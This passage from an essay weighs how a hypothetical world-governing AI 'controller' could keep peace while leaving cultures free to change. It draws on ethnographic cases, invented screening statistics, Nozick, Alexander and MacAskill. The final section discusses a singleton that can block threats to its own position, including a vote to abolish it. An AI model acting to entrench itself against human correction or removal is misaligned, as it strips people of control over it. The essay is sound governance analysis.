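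Peace was only one reason kabuki grew. Edo became one of the largest cities in the world, trade expanded, and many more people learned to read. Peace helped make this possible, but so did new farmland and better roads. The shogunate ended partly because of outside pressure, after the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports.

### What people could still control

Cultural rivalry seems to have depended on whether people still had wealth to compete with, honors they cared about, and the authority to run their own contests. The peacekeepers differed greatly in how much of this they left alone.

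| Case | Wealth people could compete with | Honors at stake | Who ran the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagen moka, about 1945 to 1970 | Pigs, imported shells, coffee money | A big-man's name and a clan's standing | Clans and their big-men |
| Wiru, 1960s to 1980s | Wages, coffee, fewer of the old exchanges | Increasingly church and business positions | Missions and officials had much of the influence |
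| Potlatch, 1850s to 1910s | Blankets and wages | Inherited names and ranks | Families, in defiance of the law from 1885 |
| Kabuki, 1650s to 1860s | Ticket money | Fame and yearly grades | Theaters, under license and censorship |

Wealth alone did not sustain cultural rivalry. Hageners had more money in the 1990s than in the 1950s, but they spent it on elections and payments for killings, and moka, their competitive gift exchange, declined. Rivalry also depended on the status it brought, which could fade even without a ban. Willem Church (2019) traced the history of two Wampar villages elsewhere in Papua New Guinea, where war ended and Christianity arrived. Changes like these, along with an influx of foreign goods, often undermined the older ways of gaining rank. Some of the men who sided with the new order then helped shape local politics for years.

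The potlatch doesn't fit this explanation well. Families kept holding potlatches when the law gave them no authority at all, because they cared about their names and ranks and the police couldn't be everywhere. A controller could be everywhere, so Kwakwaka'wakw resistance is weak evidence of what would survive under one. In Japan the government had final authority over everything, but it usually intervened only when theaters caused trouble. Authority that the government could take back was enough for kabuki, at least while officials were busy with other matters.

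A rich controller might also spoil a contest by being generous. The Australians' shells at first let more Hageners compete, but then became so common that each was worth less. If the controller gave every family on the coast all the food and goods it wanted, nobody could win respect by giving a feast. If they wanted to, the villagers might compete over songs or boat races instead, which depend on skill.

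This account rests on five cases. Three are from neighboring parts of one island under the same colonial government, so they are far from independent. The Enga had also developed their exchanges before that government arrived. In every case, war ended alongside new trade, disease, missions, new crops or growing cities, and nobody can say how much each one mattered. Scholars may also have written more about peoples who turned war into something spectacular than about those who simply stopped competing. Among the South Fore of New Guinea, fighting ended soon after the first patrol in 1949, and many elders later said they had chosen to end it themselves. Elsewhere in the region, people stopped fighting openly but came to fear sorcery attacks instead.

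Most of these peoples also knew a time before the peace, and their peacekeepers were never secure for long. Australia governed the highlands for about forty years. About ten generations grew up without a major war under the Tokugawa, but even the Tokugawa had to worry about what foreign ships might bring.

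## How a controller's rules would decide which changes are allowed

Australian patrol officers and Tokugawa censors mostly dealt with trouble as it came up, and their successors could change their policies. The founders of a stabilizing controller would have to write its instructions in advance, and a badly worded instruction might stay in force for thousands of years.

Suppose they want the controller to end war and also to treat cultures well. They could write a content instruction, which orders it to keep each culture's practices and beliefs as they were on some date. They could write a transmission instruction, which turns Patten's test into an order: make sure that each community keeps control of how it brings up the next generation. Or they could write a peace instruction, which orders it to prevent large-scale violence and leave cultures alone. If the controller followed each instruction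 to the letter, the four processes by which cultures develop would fare very differently:

| Instruction | Change within a community | Contact | Splitting | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the content | Stops, except in details nobody recorded | Mostly stops, because it brings in new practices | Stops, because the new group's customs count as errors | Survives only through births |
| Keep control of transmission | Survives if members bring it about | Survives until outsiders begin to run the schools and media | Survives only if the controller counts the leavers as a community | Survives through births, converts and copying, but a strong culture can't absorb a weak one |
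| Keep only the peace | Survives | Survives without limit, so small cultures may disappear | Survives where the leavers can get land | Survives, except for conquest |

Under the content instruction, the controller would oppose the coastal reformers from its first day. It would also have to stop the villagers from setting up a court like the inland one, because they had no court on the recorded date.

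The transmission instruction is more attractive but leaves much undecided. When Misael moves his family to Boca Manu, his people lose control of his children's upbringing. The controller could obey by building a better school in his village or by forbidding him to leave. The instruction also doesn't define the community. If the controller treats the elders as representing the coast, it has to prevent the loss of forty families who would leave to bring up their children differently.

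The instruction to keep the peace allows the most change. A controller could follow it perfectly while the last coastal children grew up speaking the inland language. A sensible combination would be to use force only to keep the peace, and to offer schools and land to communities that ask for help. But every version requires the controller to decide what counts as peace, which is harder than it looks.

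### Why early prevention is the hard part

The controller could easily recognize an army crossing the ridge, and would stop it under all three instructions. It is harder to decide how far ahead the controller should look. To prevent violence in the next hour, it needs to watch weapons, but to prevent violence in the next thirty years, it needs to judge sermons, schoolbooks and youth clubs. Those judgments will often be wrong because very few of these lead to a massacre.

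Suppose that 10,000 new movements start in a decade, including churches, political parties, language revivals and communes, and that ten of them would lead to mass violence if nobody stepped in. The controller screens each one in its first year and breaks up those it flags. The screen catches 95 percent of the dangerous movements and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the rest. The controller therefore breaks up 9 or 10 dangerous movements and about 500 of the other 9,990. About 98 percent of the movements it breaks up would not have led to mass violence.

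The controller could instead wait for evidence of violence, such as weapons purchases or written plans. Some groups would hide the evidence until too late, and a few harmless ones would look guilty. Suppose this later check catches 80 percent of the dangerous movements and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. (All of these rates are invented. They show how the trade works, not how good a real screen would be.)

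| Out of 10,000 movements | Screen in the first year | Wait for evidence of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous movements stopped | 9.5 | 8 |
| Dangerous movements missed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Harmless movements stopped | about 500 | about 10 |

Waiting instead of screening early spares about 490 harmless movements but allows one or two more mass killings. If each would kill a hundred thousand people, many readers will think the early screen is clearly worth it. Preventing those deaths is the strongest consideration in its favor, and it would be hard to explain to the survivors of a massacre that the controller had held back to protect some communes.

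But the harmless movements may matter more than the word "communes" suggests. In 1534 a group of Anabaptists who expected the end of the world seized the German city of Münster, drove out those who refused baptism, and abolished private property. The bishop's army retook the city the next year after a siege that killed many people. The Hutterites shared the Münster Anabaptists' views on baptism and property but refused to fight. A screen trained on Münster would have flagged them at once. Rulers across Europe similarly persecuted peaceful Anabaptists as rebels for generations.

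The controller would also struggle to learn how often it was wrong. Once it has broken up a movement, nobody can know what the movement would have become, so a bad screen could run for centuries without anyone detecting its mistakes. To estimate its error rate, the controller could let one flagged movement in ten carry on. About fifty of these would turn out to be harmless, but on average one would not. It could reduce that risk by watching them closely and stepping in when weapons appeared.

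Errors accumulate when screening is repeated. If the controller checked every movement once a decade, wrongly ended 5 percent of the harmless ones each time, and made its mistakes independently, 60 percent of harmless movements would still exist after a century and 8 percent after five centuries. The mistakes would probably not be independent, since a movement that looked sinister at one check would look sinister at the next. In that case most harmless movements would survive, but those that looked sinister would disappear in the first round, and people would learn not to start others like them.

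A controller could combine the two approaches by using the early flag only to decide whom to watch. Suppose it then checks the 509 flagged movements for weapons and plans, catches nine-tenths of the dangerous ones, and wrongly accuses one in a hundred of the others. It would stop between 8 and 9 dangerous movements and about 5 harmless ones, which is better on both counts than waiting. But some 500 harmless movements would live under close watch without having done anything, and people would wonder whether their own group was among them.

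### Nozick's framework for utopia

Philosophers and writers designed world orders with small central governments long before anyone proposed putting an AI in charge of one. The best-known design is in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Earlier in the book, he argued that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Many people found this idea uninspiring, so he tried to show that the minimal state is also the best setting for utopias.

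Nozick's argument starts from the differences between people. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and several dozen others, and asks whether one kind of community could suit them all. People also rank goods such as security and adventure differently, so no single compromise would satisfy everyone.

Nozick then supposes, for the sake of argument, that one kind of community is best for everybody. He thinks people and their relationships are too complicated for anyone to design it in advance, and that people would find it more reliably by elimination. They start communities of many kinds, live in them, and leave or change the ones they don't like. Some communities die out, others split, and others gain members and are imitated. Each has to keep its members' voluntary support. People can also return to a pattern they once rejected if circumstances change, because they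 have memories and records, whereas a mutation lost in evolution can't easily be recovered.

This is cultural group selection without conquest, and it works mainly through migration and copying. It selects for practices that appeal to people who can choose, so it would favor a good school much more reliably than a demanding initiation.

The central authority has little to do under this framework. A guide to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2023) explains that the minimal state keeps membership voluntary by protecting rights, so people can leave failed communities and try again. Communities may be as strict as their members accept. On the coast, the elders could require a year-long initiation of everyone who wanted to stay in their village, and the controller would only make sure the reformers could leave.

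The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks even a minimal state would be too much government. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, which defends Nozick, reports two of Kukathas's objections. A minimal state needs taxes, which could ruin a community that produces little surplus, as a fishing village might. It must also enforce the right to leave, so it has to decide what that right requires. Kukathas concludes that people could pursue Nozick's utopia better without a state. A controller with its own wealth could do without taxes, but it could not avoid the question of exit, because somebody has to decide whether a family that leaves the village takes a share of the land, a boat, or nothing.

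Nozick says little about where new communities would find land. People may buy it, but in a fully settled world the reformers would need someone willing to sell. He also lets each community decide whether to have contact with outsiders, but admits that this is a problem for children, who ought to learn about other ways of life even if their parents would rather they didn't.

He is more helpful on dangerous ideas. In an earlier chapter he argued roughly that a state should not forbid an act that would cause harm only if the person later decided to do wrong. This rule would allow people to preach that the world is about to end and to join the preacher's commune. It would spare nearly all of the 500 harmless movements. But it assumes there is enough time between the last decision and the killing for someone to step in, and the easily made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagined would leave very little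 time.

### Alexander's Archipelago

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a similar world, with more detail about its government, in his Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He begins with two versions of the rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. The strict version forbids only direct harm, such as violence and theft. The loose version also covers indirect harm, such as tobacco advertising or anything else that makes a society worse over time. Alexander thinks indirect harms are real, but that once governments may act on them, any group can argue that another's way of life will eventually hurt somebody, and groups go back to trying to ban one another's religions and customs.

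The same reasoning applies when comparing a limited controller with an extensive one. An extensive controller uses the loose version, so every community would have a reason to persuade the controller that rival communities were a long-term threat to peace.

Alexander's solution is to let people separate. He imagines that a wizard reveals an unknown group of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice activists and free-market enthusiasts each set up islands with their own rules. A united government, UniGov, has a short list of powers:

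- It bans war, and its army stops any community that invades another.
- It stops communities from harming each other indirectly, for example through carbon emissions.
- It prevents anybody from sending media into a community that doesn't want them. Each community decides how much contact it has with the rest.
- It guarantees exit. A daughter who no longer wants to live on her parents' island can go to a UniGov office and get a free ticket out, and UniGov severely punishes any community that tries to stop her.
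- It regulates child-rearing, and sends a teacher to every community to tell children about the other islands and how to leave.

It also collects taxes, partly to discourage people from raising their children where schools are good and taxes high, then moving away to avoid paying for other children's schooling. Some of these powers are large, although Alexander says that UniGov does very little. A class written by one authority for every child in the world raises, on a smaller scale, the worry we had about a single tutor in connection with Patten's test. Whoever writes it has to decide what counts as a fair account of each island. The class also conflicts with the rule about unwanted media, since an island that wants no news of the others still has to admit the teacher. Alexander accepts this conflict for the children's sake, and he is probably right, because the right to leave is of little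 use to children who have never heard of anywhere else.

The media rule gives a community far more control over contact than it would have under Nozick, but someone has to exercise it. If the coastal elders held it, they could block the inland songs that young people are mixing with their own songs, which might end the reform.

Alexander admits that the real world has no empty islands, and he doubts that exit would do as much as its admirers hope. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and laws, yet few do so for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and relatives where they are. In practice, he suggests letting subcultures form, especially online, where they need no land. A subculture can give adults a good deal of what an island would, but it does much less to pass on a way of life, because the members' children still grow up mostly among other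 people.

The plan barely addresses communities whose ideas make them dangerous to everyone. UniGov protects islands from unwelcome media and from invasion. If people on one island taught that the rest of humanity deserved to die, UniGov presumably could not act until a fleet set out. This limited form of control works as long as mass killing requires a fleet.

### MacAskill's morally exploratory world

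In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill worried that humanity might soon fix its values for a very long time, and that those values would probably be wrong, since earlier generations confidently accepted slavery. He wrote that if that was going to happen anyway, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). He hoped for a long period of safety in which people could experiment with different societies and argue about how to live before doing anything irreversible.

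He didn't think a hands-off government could achieve this, because the cultures best at gaining military power and suppressing rivals would eventually eliminate the rest. The world would therefore have to lock in a few institutions to prevent a much more complete lock-in, which he called the lock-in paradox. His examples include protection for free speech and international rules to keep any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law keeps one company from dominating a market. He argued that a society's faster growth or higher birth rate doesn't make it morally better, and that values should spread through reason, empathy and persuasion.

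MacAskill's rule gives the central authority a power that Nozick and Alexander withhold, the power to limit how groups compete by having more children. The rule concerns countries, but the same reasoning would eventually apply to a religious group that grew as fast as the Amish.

In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objected that an authority strong enough to stop countries from competing, or to protect centuries of reflection, could itself freeze values. He guessed that competition might eventually make values converge, but that central regulation would do so much faster. His warning applies strongly to the extensive controller and less to a body that can only stop wars, though he would say that such bodies seldom keep to their original task. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who also sees danger in concentrated power, argues in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the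 Future, Part 3* that the absence of empire encourages a plurality of values. He allows that plurality might exist without permanent war, for instance because people have many different occupations.

MacAskill's later essays for Forethought give more detail on how to keep the future open. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes delaying large, irreversible decisions and attaching expiry dates to new global institutions. *Viatopia* (2026) is named for a society that doesn't know its final destination but is well placed to find a good one. Such a society would avoid war, keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill calls the list provisional and leaves the concrete form to later essays, so it isn't yet clear how he would keep options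 open while making these arrangements hard to overturn.

MacAskill's 2025 essay does contain something like Alexander's missing islands, namely space. Nearly all the resources anyone could ever use are there, and he expects that by default whoever seizes them first will keep them. If that happened, later dissenters would find space as fully owned as Earth. Reserving some of it for groups that don't exist yet would give future reformers somewhere to go. But a controller would have a reason to restrict departures, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought that a dominant institution would have to control who leaves for space. Space also wouldn't help the coastal reformers, who want to move ten miles down the shore and keep fishing.

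MacAskill says less about contact between cultures. He wants people everywhere to have good AI advisers, which could help them argue with each other but could also make them more alike if the advisers were the same. He also warns that rapid intellectual progress may produce dangerous ideas that are misguided and very catchy. He proposes better tools for reasoning, such as AI fact-checkers and an agency that rates how well AI models help people form accurate beliefs. He doesn't say what an authority should do about an idea that keeps spreading after fact-checkers refute it.

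### The case for stepping in early

Someone who favors an extensive controller can say that these designs all give too little weight to belief. According to the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatical belief did much to cause eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Among the eight are China's Taiping Rebellion, the Second World War, and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The ideologies behind them shared complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. If such beliefs regularly come before mass killing, a controller that ignores them until somebody buys weapons misses its best warning.

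Technology strengthens this argument because it could shorten the warning time. A fanatical group in 1900 needed a state, an army and years of preparation to kill a million people. If a small group could one day do it with an engineered virus, the controller might have only days between the first clear evidence and the attack. The later check missed two dangerous movements out of ten in the invented figures above, but it might miss six or seven if the evidence came that late.

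The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because most of those atrocities were committed by governments or required large armies. A limited controller would stop invasions like that of Poland, and a government that began to murder its own people would also cross its threshold for intervening. It could have prevented most of the killing without judging anyone's beliefs. The historical record therefore supports a monopoly of force at least as well as it supports policing ideas.

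The Taiping Rebellion is the strongest argument for an early screen. Hong Xiuquan, who had failed the civil service examinations, came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus. In the 1840s his followers were a small sect in southern China that smashed idols and fought with local militias. By the time the war ended in 1864, some twenty million people had died. A screen in 1847 might have flagged the sect, but the open rebellion began after government troops moved against it. Historians can't say whether Hong would have remained a local nuisance if officials had left him alone, or whether they acted too late and too feebly. Whether a movement turns violent depends partly on how the authorities treat it, so even a perfect understanding of its beliefs in the first year would not be enough to predict what it will do.

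Dangerous beliefs may also be mainstream. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist pointed to the anticommunist massacres of 1965 and 1966 in Indonesia, in which between 500,000 and a million people died, with Western encouragement. A co-author replied that fanatical anticommunism had driven these killings too, and that fanatical ideas can become normal. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a controller screening for new movements would miss dangerous beliefs that are already widely accepted. The co-author also argued that liberal democracies correct themselves through a free press, independent courts and elections. An extensive controller would have none of these unless its founders built them in. If it were certain of its forecasts, sorted movements into safe and dangerous, and used any means to stop the dangerous ones, it would come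 close to the essay's description of fanaticism.

Early screening may also change how everybody else behaves. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after the June 2013 revelations about American mass surveillance, although nobody had forbidden people to read them. Founding a church is very different from reading an encyclopedia, but founders have more to lose than readers, so screening might deter them too.

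Deterrence could easily prevent more movements than the screen's own errors. If one in five would-be founders decided not to risk it, 2,000 of the 10,000 movements would never begin, four times as many as the screen wrongly stopped. The controller's statistics would not include them. The danger would fall by less than a fifth, because people who are sure that God has chosen them are probably the hardest to discourage.

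On the coast, the reformers would know that the controller treated the quarrel over the initiation as a source of tension. The elders could truthfully report them for stirring up young people against their parents. Some reformers would then decide that a three-week initiation wasn't worth having a file kept on them. The year-long version would survive, and to outsiders it would look as if the villagers preferred it.

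The technological argument for close surveillance still applies. If weapons of mass killing became as easy to make as Bostrom imagined, even a limited controller would have to watch everyone closely. But it could watch only for weapons materials and the making of weapons. Where that is possible, it would catch a member of a quiet, respectable church who is building a bomb, whom a screen for alarming beliefs would miss.

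### Whether anyone could change the rules

Suppose the founders settle all this and give the controller a list of disputes that communities may carry on without interference, covering religion, language, marriage, rank and songs. Two hundred years later, the coastal villagers are fighting over something that isn't on the list. AI copies of dead elders, made from recordings, have begun to speak at village meetings, and half the village wants them to vote on the initiation. The controller can forbid the dispute, or it can ask what the founders would have thought. In another Forethought essay, MacAskill compares reloading an original AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. The ghosts' answers would reflect the views of the eighteenth century.

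A list like this would itself be a preserved culture, because it would hold everyone to one generation's idea of which arguments are healthy. It would also shape every other culture, since people would learn to have only the arguments on the list.

Thomas Jefferson proposed a remedy for this problem in a 1789 letter to Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would die within roughly that time. MacAskill cites the letter in support of the expiry dates he proposes. He also cites Intelsat, the international body that built the first worldwide satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought them into force four years later. Countries other than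 the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

Madison objected that if every law lapsed at once, nobody's property would be secure, and factions would fight over each renewal. His objection is much stronger for a controller than for an ordinary state, because if the ban on war expired every 19 years, ambitious governments would prepare for war before each expiry.

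Expiry dates can also fail in the opposite way, through repeated renewal. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001 with several surveillance powers due to lapse at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made most of them permanent, and it kept extending the others until three lapsed in 2020. Legislators seldom want to be responsible for ending a security measure just before an attack. People who had known only the controller's peace might likewise vote for renewal every time.

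The founders could avoid both problems by giving different rules different defaults. The ban on large-scale violence would stay in force unless people changed it. Any power beyond that, such as screening movements or settling school disputes, would end on a fixed date unless people renewed it. If people forgot to renew these powers, could not agree or did not care, the controller would go back to only preventing large-scale violence.

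Somebody would still have to vote on the renewals. The four thousand villagers would have about one vote in two million, so a simple world majority could impose any rule on them. Communities could have sole power over rules that affect only themselves, but it is often unclear which rules those are. For example, the inland parents would want a say in what coastal schools taught about the old raids.

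MacAskill suggests the founders should fix a way of reasoning and leave the conclusions open. He thinks people can use a somewhat mistaken method of moral reflection to correct its own errors, whereas a somewhat mistaken moral view tends to resist correction. A reviewer in Prospect also likes the idea, and recommends looking past any particular religious or sexual morality to broader "meta-values" that keep a society capable of improvement.

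But a commitment to open-minded reflection is itself cultural, and many peoples don't share it. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* credits recent moral progress to free speech, markets, toleration and the rule of law. A controller that required these inside every village would be spreading one civilization's institutions. Schliesser complains that MacAskill pays little attention to conscience, and a villager who believes her ancestors forbid any change to the initiation would have good reason to agree. Nozick would let her live by that belief as long as she didn't impose it on people who wanted to leave. His approach seems better here, because the controller can keep the world open to exploration without requiring each community to explore.

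The hardest rule to make amendable is the controller's own supremacy. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its position, and a popular vote to abolish it would be such a threat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought that an institution could accept change from sources it endorses, such as voting, so its founders could order it to step down if enough people asked. A later majority might then dissolve it and go back to war, but without that order the villagers could revise everything about their lives except the controller's final authority.
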